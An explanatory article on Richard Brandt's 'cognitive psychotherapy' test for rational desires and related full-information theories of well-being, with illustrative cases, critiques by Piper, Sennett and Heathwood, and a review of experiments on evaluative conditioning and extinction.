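# Testing which desires survive the facts: Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy and full-information accounts of rational desire

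## What it means to test a desire against the facts

In moral philosophy, a full-information account is a theory on which what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, depends on what she would want if she knew everything relevant. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a closely related test for desires themselves, counting a desire as rational if it would survive, or arise from, repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy, though it is not a clinical therapy.

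Two cases in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) show why anyone would want such a test. In one, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. In the other, someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it if she tried it, so her indifference does not show that she would gain nothing from eating some. In both cases the person's current desires are a poor guide to her good, and the natural remedy is to ask what she would want if she knew better.

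### Wrong about the means, or wrong about the end

How much of that repair is needed depends on why the woman wants to marry. Suppose she wants a happy life and believes that this man will give her one. Her desire to marry him is then an instrumental desire, a desire for something as a means to something else. When she learns the facts, she loses that belief and no longer wants to marry him, but her desire for a happy life does not change.

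Now suppose she wants to be married to him for its own sake, which would make her desire intrinsic. Brandt gave a test for intrinsic desires in his 1969–70 address to the American Philosophical Association, which Sennett quotes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. The person puts out of mind every thought about the thing's probable consequences, and every other thought about it that is not part of its concept. If she still wants it, the desire is intrinsic, wherever it came from. Donald Hubin imagines a woman who has so often turned on a tap and enjoyed a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps whether or not she gets a drink. Her desire began as a desire for a means and has become intrinsic.

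Hardly anyone objects to correcting instrumental desires. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin. If someone tells him what is in the bottle, he will put it down, and nobody will say that telling him interfered with his values.

Intrinsic desires are harder to test. Unlike a belief, a desire for something for its own sake does not describe the world, so it is not obvious what a fact could contradict. Hume concluded that where a passion involves no false supposition and no ill-chosen means, "the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it", a passage that lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare pair with Brandt's work. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) sets out the modern form of the argument, then resists the conclusion that others draw from it. If reason only finds means to ends, two people with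 different ultimate values could keep them through any amount of evidence without either making a mistake in reasoning.

Brandt avoided this problem by making the criticism causal. He argued that exposure to facts can weaken, remove or create an intrinsic desire, not that facts can contradict one. He measured a desire's rationality by what it would become under the greatest possible influence of evidence and logic. This leads to a psychological dispute about whether facts really change intrinsic desires. It also leads to a philosophical dispute, because even if a desire does fade when its owner thinks hard about the facts, we still need a reason to count that against the desire. Sennett suggests that Brandt worked only with intrinsic desires because they are the most likely to resist facts, while the influence of facts on instrumental desires needs little argument.

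One can avoid both disputes by denying that intrinsic desires ever need correcting. Hubin does this, on Sobel's account of his view. If a person gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, that is a sign that she never intrinsically desired it. The woman wanted companionship, say, and was wrong about where to find it. This redescription is plausible in her case but less so in others. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Heathwood thinks the man does not want the pie as a means to anything, so the desire is intrinsic, yet he still seems better off not satisfying it.

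### The general form and its history

Most of the theories fit one schema:

*X is good for A if and only if A would want X under conditions C.*

A is a person, X is something she might get or do, and C lists the improvements to her knowledge, imagination or reasoning. Because the schema runs in both directions, it can rule out the marriage and rule in the pineapple. Its defenders usually also hold, as Sobel explains, that X is good for A *because* she would want it with those improvements. On a rival view, her informed desire would only be a reliable sign that X was already good for her.

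The versions differ mostly in what they take C to be. An early version is the test of "competent judges" that John Stuart Mill used to rank pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill wrote that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all who have experienced both decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling that they ought to prefer it. Where the judges disagree, the majority decides. C is therefore acquaintance with both options. Mill's judges are other people, and they rank pleasures for everybody, whereas later writers ask what the person herself would prefer. Sobel credits Mill with dropping the idea that a person's good consists in pleasure or any other fixed end. That is a generous reading, since Mill opens the same chapter by calling pleasure and freedom from pain the only things desirable as ends.

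Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, brought the test much closer to its modern form. In *Methods of Ethics*, he started from Thomas Hobbes's claim that whatever a man desires is what he calls good, and saw two problems with it. People drink champagne that they know will disagree with them, because they foresee the after-effects without feeling them in advance. People also desire things that turn out to be "mere dust and ashes in the eating", and so were only apparently good for them. Sidgwick therefore identified the good with what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what attaining it would be like. The forecast has to be emotional too because the champagne drinker already has the intellectual one.

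A good result can still have bad consequences, so Sidgwick needed a further definition for a person's good on the whole. He considered defining it as what the person would desire now if he foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. The definition relies on present desire rather than the absence of later regret because some ways of living change what people want, and a man may end up with "the life of a contented pig" and regret nothing. Sidgwick thought it "somewhat paradoxical" to claim that the definition captures what people ordinarily mean by their good, though he accepted it as a way of making the ordinary meaning precise. It attracted him because it mentioned only facts, actual or hypothetical, and contained no separate judgment of value. In the end he preferred a definition that gave reason an authority of its own.

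John Rawls took up the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and applied it to whole plans of life. On his account, which Heathwood traces to Sidgwick, a person's good is determined by the plan she would choose if she knew all the relevant facts and thought carefully about how living out each alternative would go. Rawls called this way of choosing deliberative rationality.

In his 1969–70 address, Brandt defined an irrational desire as one that would not survive, in a given person, vivid awareness of propositions that it is possible to know. He counted any other desire as rational. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he named the process of testing desires this way "cognitive psychotherapy" and described it at length. He also counted as rational any desire that the process would produce, including desires the person does not yet have, like the one for pineapple. Sidgwick had asked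 for a perfect forecast without saying how anyone could get one. Brandt replaced this with a procedure that a person could at least begin to carry out, and he defended it with psychological research.

Economists had meanwhile come to focus on preferences in a different way. Early in the twentieth century, A. C. Pigou still thought welfare consisted in states of mind, and he used desires to measure them. Heathwood recounts that later economists dropped the states of mind and treated satisfied preferences as welfare itself. In 1977 John Harsanyi wrote that in deciding what is good for an individual "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Sobel lists Harsanyi among those who meant informed preferences.

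In 1986, the philosopher James Griffin agreed that he would want very different things if he fully appreciated all the possible objects of desire, but he doubted that he would be glad to receive them without first being educated to appreciate them. Peter Railton's account of the same year changed the schema to meet worries of this kind. Railton imagines a person, A, who becomes A+ when given full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. In a passage quoted in Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*, he asks what A+ would want her ordinary self to want, rather than what she would want for herself. Later writers call this the adviser model.

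David Lewis (1989) and Michael Smith (1994) were concerned more with value and reasons for action than with well-being. On Sobel's reading, Lewis's idealised person needs a perfectly accurate imagination but does not need to know every truth. Sobel suggests that Smith may have valued informed desires for a different reason, because they are the desires of a more rational agent.

### Four things to define

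Philosophers have used the test to define rational desire, the good, a person's well-being and her reasons for action. An objection to one of these uses may not apply to another.

Brandt's use of "rational" differs from a common one. Parfit (2001) ties reasons to the facts and the rationality of a desire to the person's beliefs. In that sense, the woman's desire to marry may be perfectly rational because it makes sense given what she believes, even though the facts give her no reason to go ahead. Brandt's definition makes the desire irrational if she could come to know those facts and taking them in would end it. He is judging the desire itself and not accusing her of muddled thinking.

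A judgment that something is good concerns the thing wanted. Brandt proposed that "rationally desired" could replace "good" without losing any identifiable point that philosophers had used "good" to make. Sennett calls this the substitution thesis and is suspicious of the word "identifiable". If Brandt counts as identifiable only the points that a purely descriptive phrase can express, the thesis is trivially true.

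Well-being is narrower, covering only what is non-morally good for a particular person. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, describes it as what people seek when they pursue their own self-interest or try to benefit someone else. Not every informed desire is relevant to it. A daughter might give up a career she loves to nurse a sick parent, knowing exactly what she is losing. She does what she most wants to do with full information, and it may still be worse for her. This is why Mill set aside feelings of moral obligation and why Sidgwick considered only what a man desires for himself. Sobel admits that it has proved difficult to say exactly which informed desires count toward well-being.

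Accounts of reasons for action have usually not included such a restriction. The daughter's informed concern for her parent can give her a reason to stay at home whether or not staying is good for her, so her case is a problem for a theory of well-being but not for a theory of reasons.

### Why people find the test attractive

Every version tries to combine two thoughts. The first is that a person's good must connect with what moves her. Railton, whom Heathwood quotes, says that whatever is intrinsically valuable for someone must be connected with what would appeal to him to some extent, "at least if he were rational and aware". It is hard to believe that anyone benefits from things she doesn't care about and never will. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle makes a similar point about judging whole lives, saying that the goals by which we measure a person's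 success should not be completely alien to her own.

The other thought is that informed desires seem better than ignorant ones. The examples of the sweetheart and the pineapple support this, as does our habit of finding out more about a job or a town before deciding whether we want it.

Connection with the person and fuller information are in tension. A theory that counted only actual desires would keep the closest possible connection with the person, but it would also endorse the doomed marriage. Each addition to her knowledge makes the verdict look wiser but connects it less closely to the woman who has to live with it. With his closing clause, "at least if he were rational and aware", Railton already gives up some of that connection to make room for the information.

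Heathwood doubts that the trade is necessary. He argues that eating the pie *is* good in itself for the man who badly wants it, but bad for him overall because the allergic reaction will frustrate many of his other desires, such as not feeling sick and going on a hike. Adding up his actual desires gives the right answer without guessing whether he would stop wanting the pie if he knew about the allergy. The same method works for the marriage, which would frustrate many of the woman's later desires. Pineapple is harder because there is no present desire to count, although the first bite might create one and satisfy it at the same moment. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, notes that Lin has also argued that a theory of welfare can do without idealisation. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information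 approach unworkable, but by 2009 he thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available, despite serious remaining objections.

### When the mistake is about what exists

The woman is wrong about what her marriage would be like, but the man she wants to marry exists. Some discoveries lead to an ontology change, which is a change in a person's or other agent's view of what exists, after which the object of a desire may no longer be well defined. For example, someone who wants her soul to outlive her body, and then concludes that there are no souls, cannot simply look for a better means to the same end.

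In this test, she takes in the new facts as fully and vividly as possible and then sees what she wants. The test looks useful here because she does not have to decide beforehand what, if anything, her old desire was really about. She would have to decide that if she kept the value by reinterpreting it as being about whatever souls turned out to be.

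## How to run Brandt's procedure on a desire

Brandt set out his procedure on page 113 of *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. The person confronts a desire with relevant information by going over that information repeatedly, "in an ideally vivid way" and at an appropriate time. Sennett counts almost a hundred pages on psychotherapy and psychological research that Brandt wrote to explain and defend these conditions.

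Adrian Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, gives an example that helps illustrate the steps. An infant learns to associate condensed milk with being looked after. As an adult, he has an overwhelming craving for it, which he indulges instead of turning to friends for comfort. Piper thinks Brandt would call the craving irrational. The man could try to test this himself.

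### Isolating the desire

He first checks whether he wants the milk for its own sake. He applies Brandt's test for intrinsic desires (restated more technically on pages 24 to 32 of the book) by setting aside thoughts of what drinking the milk will lead to, such as a good night's sleep. If the craving disappears along with the thought of sleep, it was instrumental, and he only needs to learn whether milk helps people sleep. Stuart Rosenbaum, whom Sennett cites, holds that an instrumental desire is just a belief about how to satisfy an intrinsic one.

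If the craving remains, the procedure applies to it. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, cites page 111 of Brandt's book for the restriction to intrinsic desires, and thinks everyone in the debate about desire and welfare accepts that restriction.

Isolating a desire takes judgment. The milk comforts the man, and he has to decide whether the comfort is part of what he wants or only a consequence of drinking it. If he wants comfort, the milk is a means, and his mistake is about where else he could find it. Brandt's procedure is meant for the harder case, in which he still wants the milk even when he isn't thinking about comfort.

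### Collecting the facts

Next he collects the available information, which for Brandt means accepted science, public evidence, and logic. According to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, information is available if a person could in theory learn it through the scientific theories and methods of his time. His information therefore includes nutrition findings he has never heard of, but not discoveries scientists will make a century from now.

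Few people could collect all of that. According to Piper, Brandt distinguishes on page 72 between objective rationality, which is based on all the available and relevant information, and subjective rationality, which is based on the beliefs that a person's evidence supports at the time. A man who tests his craving at home, with a few articles about sugar and his own memories, can at best find out whether it is subjectively rational.

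He also has to know which facts are relevant. In a 1972 version of the procedure, quoted in Shope's *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires* (1978), Brandt asked for every knowable fact that would strengthen or weaken the desire. So the man cannot collect only the facts against condensed milk. If the thought that it is cheap and keeps for years would make him want it more, he has to include that too.

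Under this rule, a fact is relevant because it affects the desire. The man may guess that the sugar content will make a difference to him and that the colour of the tin will not, but he can be sure only after rehearsing both facts. So in practice he will have to start rehearsing facts before he has finished collecting them.

### Rehearsing them, with nothing added

According to the MIT notes, a person who considers information in an ideally vivid way is alert, has plenty of vivid detail in mind and has "no hesitation or doubt" that the information is true. The man should picture an evening alone with the milk, and an evening with a friend who listens to him, in as much detail as he can manage, rather than just read the label on the tin. He may not know when he has done this well enough, and the philosopher David Velleman doubts that any one way of picturing a fact is the ideal one.

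He also cannot picture everything at once. Brandt admitted this on page 76, when discussing choices between actions, and on page 78 he accepted that our limited minds make us fall short of ideal rationality. He advised representing the outcomes as vividly and as equally as possible. Piper replies that without a further standard for what counts as adequate representation, we are free to treat any consideration that failed to influence a choice as irrelevant to it. The same problem arises for the craving. If thinking of the friend does not change the craving, the man cannot easily tell whether friendship has no bearing on what he wants or whether he pictured it badly.

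The conditions on repetition and timing make most sense given Brandt's theory of learning, which treats many desires as habits of response. One vivid thought will seldom undo a habit of thirty years, so the man has to go over the facts many times. He also has to think of the fact and the milk together if the fact is to change his response to the milk, so it is better to do this with the tin in his hand than while he is busy with his tax return.

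Brandt also ruled out influence from the prestige of another person, evaluative language, extrinsic reward or punishment, and artificially induced states of feeling such as relaxation (p. 113). A doctor may tell the man what condensed milk does to his teeth, but the man must not be persuaded because he is in awe of doctors. Nobody may call the craving childish, pay him for each day without milk, or hypnotize him.

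According to Sennett, Brandt's reason was that any of these might introduce someone's values. If a man gives up condensed milk because he feels ashamed, he is responding to what other people think of him, which tells us little about whether he would still crave it after considering the facts.

Sennett doubts that Brandt chose the right conditions to allow and exclude. Repetition, vividness and good timing, which Brandt kept, are not obviously part of appreciating a fact either. Someone who learns a mountain's height from a reliable map can rationally believe it without vividly imagining it forty times. Sennett allows that the conditions Brandt kept seem easier to justify than some he excluded, because they do not seem to depend on earlier value judgments. This is a fair reason to exclude praise and payment. It is a much weaker reason to exclude relaxation, which does not favour one desire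 over another and which some therapists think helps people take in information.

Many of the therapies that gave Brandt confidence in his procedure combined facts with relaxation or hypnosis, so their success does not show that the facts alone would have worked.

### Reading the result

After enough rehearsal, the man thinks about condensed milk again and notices what he wants. If he still craves it for its own sake, the craving is rational in Brandt's sense. If the craving has gone, it was irrational. Any new desire the procedure produces, perhaps for company in the evenings, is also rational.

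Brandt classed every desire as either rational or irrational. Sennett finds no argument for excluding a third category and suggests that desires the facts would alter are irrational, those they would create or strengthen are rational, and those they would not affect are non-rational.

This seems an improvement because it separates desires that the facts support from desires that the facts cannot affect. A preference for blue over green might survive any number of rehearsals, but it is odd to call it rational for that reason. The difference matters more for the stubborn desires that people acquire in early childhood, which count as rational on Brandt's definition if no amount of reflection changes them.

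For Brandt, whether a desire is rational depends on what *would* happen to it if its owner considered the relevant facts, so it can be rational even if she has never thought about it. Shope objects to definitions that rest on such conditionals. He would ask instead how much the relevant factors have influenced the person in her actual situation. If two people have the same robust desire but only one has ever considered the facts, Brandt judges both desires alike, while Shope's approach could distinguish them.

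### How thinking could change a desire

Piper summarises the mechanism that Brandt took from the psychology of conditioning. In classical conditioning, something neutral repeatedly accompanies something a creature naturally finds pleasant, until the creature responds to the neutral thing as it did to the pleasant one. For example, an infant likes being held and gets milk when someone holds him, and in time he wants the milk.

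Direct conditioning pairs the thought of an experience with a stimulus. Piper describes the thought of something pleasant repeatedly occurring with an unpleasant stimulus until the person draws back from it. Piper also imagines children who connect the desire to play with their parents' disapproval and grow into joyless adults averse to relaxation and humour.

Both processes depend on contiguity, meaning that the two things occur close together. Through stimulus generalization, someone who has learned to like one thing will also like similar things, and will like them more the more similar they are. The man with the craving might therefore also be fond of custard, and a little less fond of plain milk.

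Not every desire starts this way. In the abstract of a late paper in *Preferences* (edited by Fehige and Wessels, 1998), Brandt set aside bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, which he attributed to chemical imbalances. He added that evolution made many events pleasant, since creatures that did not enjoy and want them would not have survived. Conditioning builds on these natural pleasures, and Brandt thought this link between past pleasure and present desire made rational criticism possible.

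If people learn desires, they may also be able to unlearn them. Piper describes three methods:

- **Counterconditioning** puts an unpleasant stimulus where the pleasant one used to be, so that the person learns the opposite response.
- **Inhibition** leaves the pleasant stimulus out. The formerly neutral thing keeps turning up without it, and the attraction gradually fades, which psychologists call extinction.
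- **Discrimination** draws attention to the differences between the thing the person responds to and other things that resemble it. Brandt discusses it on pages 107 and 108, and Piper considers it the most important of the methods for his argument.

In Brandt's procedure, the person supplies the stimuli by thinking, which Brandt called verbal self-stimulation, rather than having an experimenter supply them as in a laboratory. The man pictures himself opening a tin of milk with nobody there to look after him. Imagining the milk without the comfort is a trial of inhibition. He remembers feeling sick after the third tin, which works as counterconditioning. He also reminds himself that the milk used to come from a parent and that he now opens the tin himself, which trains him to discriminate between the two situations. An electric shock might put him off faster, but it would be a punishment somebody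 had attached to the milk, whereas the sickness is a fact about drinking too much of it.

This account explains how a fact could affect a desire without contradicting it. However, conditioning does not depend on truth. If the man wrongly believed that condensed milk contained ground glass, and pictured this vividly enough, the thought would presumably weaken his craving at least as well as any fact about sugar. Brandt's procedure excludes falsehoods only through its rule about which information to use. Piper makes the related complaint that Brandt conflates conditioning, an associative process, with deliberation, a rational one. In Piper's view, Brandt has found a way to distinguish psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

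The complaint is strongest against counterconditioning, where the man need not learn anything new about the milk. It is weaker against discrimination, because when he sees that the milk and the care were separate things, he notices something true that his craving had led him to overlook.

Brandt expected readers to resist the psychology. On page 2 he promised to state the generalizations he was relying on and, where possible, the evidence for them. He added that even if they needed modification, his book would still show how to derive normative principles from psychological theory, and later philosophers could do the same with better theories. His critic Norman Daniels, whom Sennett quotes, thought that classical learning theory might be only a fragment of an adequate one, and noted how little Brandt had done to connect it with recent cognitive psychology. Brandt's point about better theories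 defends his method, but it gives no reason to trust a particular verdict until experiments show that vivid thoughts can extinguish a desire.

### Four kinds of mistaken desire

On pages 115 to 126, Brandt describes four ways people come to have desires that the facts would correct. Piper illustrates each.

**False beliefs.** Someone wants to become a stockbroker because he thinks it will satisfy his parents' wish for his lifelong financial security. He then discovers that they care more about his happiness, and that they don't think happiness requires so much money. As described, the desire looks instrumental, so the discovery should end it without any special procedure. The case calls for cognitive psychotherapy only if he has come to want the job for its own sake, as the woman in Hubin's example came to want to turn on taps. He can then lose the false belief quickly and still have the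 desire, which he will have to gradually weaken by rehearsing what he has learned.

**Artificial arousal in cultural transmission.** People pick up some desires and aversions from advertising or the prejudices of their culture, without having experienced the thing itself. Piper gives the example of disliking a low-prestige occupation that may be quite satisfying in practice. The relevant facts are what the work is like from day to day, which the person who dislikes it has never learned.

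Heathwood describes watching infomercials late at night until he wants nothing more than a vacuum cleaner attachment that cuts hair. He denies that this origin alone makes the desire defective. On his theory, getting the attachment benefits him only if he still wants it when it arrives. If he is delighted with it, he is better off, even though advertising produced the desire.

Brandt could agree with Heathwood that an advertisement does not by itself discredit the desire it creates, since Brandt asks only whether the desire would survive the facts. They disagree about a satisfied customer who would have stopped wanting a gadget if he had thought hard about it. Heathwood says the customer benefits from the gadget, while on Brandt's definition his desire for it is irrational. Heathwood's answer is supported by the fact that the customer is happy with his purchase and nobody is going to make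 him think it through.

**Generalization from untypical cases.** A woman once bitten by a dog now assumes that all dogs are apt to bite. Her aversion has spread by stimulus generalization from that dog to every animal that looks like it. In many such cases, the person already believes that most dogs are harmless but still crosses the road to avoid them. Brandt's method adds the most to ordinary information in these cases. The person needs to recall, again and again, how other dogs differ from the one that bit her, and to do so while thinking about a particular dog.

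**Exaggeration by early deprivation.** Childhood poverty may leave a person with a drive to accumulate wealth, childhood powerlessness with a drive to accumulate power, and neglect with a drive for recognition. Piper doubts that reflecting on the cause would remove the drive. A rich woman who remembers how poor she was may congratulate herself and want money even more, or the desire may be so deep in her character that nothing will change it.

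Deprivation also raises a difficulty about what the test should measure. Nearly everyone wants some money, and the woman's mistake is wanting it too strongly. If reflection halves her desire for wealth, the facts have corrected the desire without removing it. Checking only whether the desire remains would miss this correction.

Brandt's later work comes closer to dealing with this. The abstract that Fehige and Wessels print concerns preferences, and Brandt defines preferring one thing to another as desiring it more. A preference is open to rational criticism if vividly representing confirmed beliefs would reverse or strengthen it. He now lists seven sources of error instead of four. He keeps generalization from abnormal cases and false or unjustified beliefs, and "suggestions by teachers" covers part of what he had said about culture. Early deprivation is no longer listed separately. The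 additions include temporary motivational states and overlooking unpleasant facts about the object. For example, when a man fills his shopping trolley while hungry, his temporary hunger explains the mistake without any appeal to childhood trauma.

All these classifications concern how a desire arose, but the test concerns how it responds to facts now, so a desire with a bad origin can still pass. Shope compares this to a belief that begins in prejudice but that evidence later supports, and complains that Brandt ignores the corresponding possibility for desires. Someone might take up medicine because of a snobbish upbringing and find, after years of seeing patients, excellent reasons to continue. On the definition in Brandt's book, her desire is rational if it would survive the facts, including the facts about the snobbery. The four kinds are best taken as advice about which desires might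 fail the test.

### Replacing "good" with "rationally desired"

Brandt also used the procedure to give a reforming definition of "good" (pp. 127–128). A reforming definition gives people a clearer replacement for a word rather than reporting what they mean by it. Instead of "friendship is good", people would say that friendship is rationally desired, meaning that someone's desire for it would survive or arise from cognitive psychotherapy. A psychologist could in principle investigate whether that is true.

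Brandt thought that the replacement loses no identifiable point that philosophers have used "good" to make. He also thought that it lets us say things we want to say but can't express with "good", which is "not flexible enough" for raising the important questions about desires. For example, the woman who grew up poor can ask whether her desire for wealth would survive vivid thoughts about her childhood, or how much it would weaken. The question "Is wealth good?" does not distinguish between these possibilities.

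Because of this definition, Brandt had to keep value words out of the procedure. If he had said that a desire is rational when it survives the facts that *ought* to matter, or that a *wise* person would dwell on, we would need to know what ought to matter before we could run the test, and could not use the test to explain what is good. For the same reason, he could not let a therapist call a desire unworthy during the procedure. Daniels describes the ambition behind this as an empiricist constraint, on which justification in ethics rests "on facts and logic alone". He also attributes to Brandt what he calls a disalienation constraint, that a moral code must appeal to desires a person has or would rationally have, and argues that Brandt cannot consistently satisfy both.

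A drawback of doing without value words is that Brandt cannot fault a desire that survives his procedure. Piper distinguishes an elite interpretation of Mill's competent judges, on which their experience lets them recognise a pleasure that is already higher, from a democratic one, on which a pleasure becomes higher because they choose it. Piper reads Mill in the elite way and Brandt in the democratic way. For Brandt, nothing about the content of a desire makes it rational, and a person who still craves condensed milk after the procedure has not failed to notice anything. To say otherwise, Brandt would need an independent standard for desires, which he was trying to avoid.

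Sennett's main objection to the definition comes from R. M. Hare, who held that moral language is prescriptive as well as descriptive. On this view, calling friendship good is partly a way of guiding people towards it. A report that friendship would remain attractive after forty rehearsals guides only people who already care about the result. If Hare is right, "rationally desired" leaves out part of the meaning of "good". Brandt discusses Hare several times in the book, but Sennett is not persuaded that he answers the objection, and points out that Brandt gave only two examples to support his claim that nothing identifiable would be lost. A reformer may choose to give up part of a word's meaning, but Brandt would then have to defend that choice, since he promised no such loss.

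### When to stop

Brandt noticed a problem with repetition. On page 144, in a passage quoted by Piper, he says that nearly all learned desires would turn out to be irrational if a desire failed whenever repeated reminders of how it was learned could conceivably weaken it. He mentions a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness. Someone who came to love carols because they accompanied presents could repeatedly remind himself that a carol is not a present.

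Brandt's solution was to count a desire as irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". Piper argues that this achieves nothing, because "would" still concerns an imagined situation, which returns Brandt to what could conceivably happen. That inference is too quick, because we know that a wine glass dropped on a stone floor would break, even though it could conceivably bounce. Piper has a stronger objection to the alternative. If Brandt had written that rehearsal *will* diminish the desire, he would have had to wait and see in every case, and he could not have argued in advance, as he wanted to, that benevolent desires are rational.

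The word "actually" still leaves open how many rehearsals to allow. Here is an invented example. A man wants a gadget that he has seen advertised, and he also wants to be rich. Both desires start at a strength of 100. Each rehearsal of the facts takes 20% off what remains of his desire for the gadget and 1% off what remains of his desire for wealth. After *n* rehearsals their strengths are:

*gadget = 100 × 0.8ⁿ*

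*wealth = 100 × 0.99ⁿ*

After 10 rehearsals, his desire for the gadget is down to about 11, and his desire for wealth is still at about 90. If he stops there, he will conclude that wanting the gadget was irrational and that wanting to be rich is fine. If he continues to 200 rehearsals without learning any new facts, his desire for wealth falls to about 13, nearly as low as his desire for the gadget was when he dismissed it.

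The verdict therefore depends on the stopping rule. If a desire fails when it drops below half its original strength, the gadget fails at the fourth rehearsal and wealth at the sixty-ninth, and we would still have to decide whether sixty-nine rehearsals are too many. If a desire fails only when it vanishes, both survive any number of rehearsals, because each rehearsal removes only a percentage of what remains. If we judge each desire by its long-run limit, both fail, because that limit is zero.

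Brandt's phrase "to the extent" suggests reporting how much of a desire is lost instead of judging it rational or irrational. After 10 rehearsals, the man would report losing 89% of one desire and 10% of the other. This suits exaggerated desires, like the drive for wealth after a poor childhood, but the percentages still depend on when he stops rehearsing. It also fits badly with definitions on which every desire is either rational or irrational.

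A better stopping rule comes from page 11 of the book, where Brandt speaks of a desire "maximally influenced by evidence and logic". This suggests that the man should continue until further rehearsal would make no difference. The rule contains no value words, unlike the natural advice to stop when he has thought about it *enough*. But under it, every desire that wears away slowly counts as irrational, perhaps including the one for Christmas carols, and he would find the rule very hard to follow. Suppose he also wants to play the piano, and each rehearsal removes a fifth of whatever strength that desire has above 60.

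| Rehearsals | Gadget | Wealth | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 11 | 90 | 64 |
| 50 | 0 | 61 | 60 |
| 200 | 0 | 13 | 60 |

After 50 rehearsals he wants wealth and the piano about equally. His desire for the piano has settled, but his desire for wealth is falling by about 0.6 points with each rehearsal and will keep falling. Nobody can detect a change that small by introspection, so he could easily conclude that both desires had settled.

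By the two-hundredth rehearsal he may also be bored, and the boredom itself could weaken the desire. Reciting the multiplication table whenever he thought of money might weaken his desire for wealth too, and the table is also true and available information. The test therefore requires the desire to weaken because of what he is thinking about, and a lower rating doesn't show whether it did.

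## Whether vivid facts change what people want

Experimenters can separate the effect of facts from the effect of boredom better than someone rehearsing the facts at home, because they can compare people who took in a fact with similar people who did not. Psychologists and doctors have tested several parts of Brandt's procedure this way, usually for reasons unrelated to philosophy.

### Unlearning a like

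Brandt's theory of learning predicts that people will come to like neutral things that accompany pleasant ones, and that the liking will fade when the pleasant things stop coming.

The first prediction has strong support. In a typical experiment, people repeatedly see an unfamiliar symbol next to a pleasant picture, and afterwards they like the symbol more. Psychologists call this change evaluative conditioning. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, pooled 214 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.52. *d* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

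The second prediction is shakier. Experimenters test it through extinction, showing the symbol many times without the picture. In their meta-analysis, Hofmann and colleagues found weaker effects after extinction than before it, but the liking did not vanish. Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues (2020), in *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning*, describe the remaining effects as still substantial. *Once in contact always in contact*, the title of an early paper by Baeyens, Crombez and colleagues (1988), is therefore too strong a summary of what happens after extinction.

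Some of the apparent fading may come from asking people twice. *Is evaluative conditioning really resistant to extinction?* (Gawronski, Gast and De Houwer, 2015) reported three experiments with 784 participants, in which extinction lowered people's stated liking only if they had also rated the items beforehand. An indirect measure, which infers liking from people's responses to other things, did not change in either case. The researchers concluded that extinction had changed how people expressed a judgment but not the underlying evaluation. A follow-up with 2,181 participants, *Testing the judgment-related account for the extinction of evaluative conditioning* (2020), again found no extinction on an indirect measure, this time a more sensitive one. But in that study, rating any items beforehand was enough to lower the later ratings, so the explanation is still unsettled.

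Suppose someone tests a desire at home by rating a craving, rehearsing the facts and rating the craving again. The first rating may help lower the second, so the drop may not be due entirely to the facts.

Hughes and colleagues ran seven preregistered studies with 1,071 participants. They taught people to like or dislike invented brand names and Chinese characters by linking them to pictures of good or disgusting food, then tried to undo those likes and dislikes. Removing the link and counterconditioning both generally failed, although counterconditioning succeeded in one experiment in which the researchers swapped the food pictures for pictures of the opposite kind.

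Some evidence points the other way. In *Loneliness and the persistence of fear*, 782 people's liking for images that had accompanied something positive was weaker two weeks after extinction than at first, though ordinary forgetting might have produced much the same fall. Learned dislikes seem to behave similarly to learned likes. In *Costly pain avoidance and its impact on the modulation and extinction*, a 2025 experiment with just over 30 people, a cue that had signalled pain became less unpleasant after extinction (*d* = 0.59) but remained more unpleasant than a cue that had always been safe (*d* = 0.76).

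All these experimenters created the likes they then tried to remove. People who examine their desires have usually had them for years, so the meta-analysis *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) is more relevant. It covers attempts to change existing attitudes and behaviour, with 505 effect sizes from 23,845 participants. The average effect was *g* = 0.21 (*g* is similar to *d*). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of treated people would score above the average untreated person. The effects were smaller when researchers measured them later, and there were some signs that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished.

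These results show that association is a weak way to change attitudes people already hold. This raises a difficulty for Brandt, because he held that facts influence desires through the associations people form when they think about those facts. The results do not show that facts would also fail to change attitudes, because a pleasant picture shown beside something is not a fact about it.

### Wanting chocolate from an empty box

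Liking a symbol is also different from wanting something. Experiments on chocolate come closer to the man with his condensed milk.

van Gucht, Vansteenwegen and colleagues (2008), in *Return of experimentally induced chocolate craving after extinction in a different context*, repeatedly gave people chocolate with a particular tray until the tray itself made them crave chocolate. They then presented the tray with nothing to eat. In their first study, with 32 participants, the craving did not extinguish. In a second, with 64, they measured craving and expectation separately. People stopped expecting chocolate, and expected it again when they returned to the original setting. Their craving did not follow this pattern.

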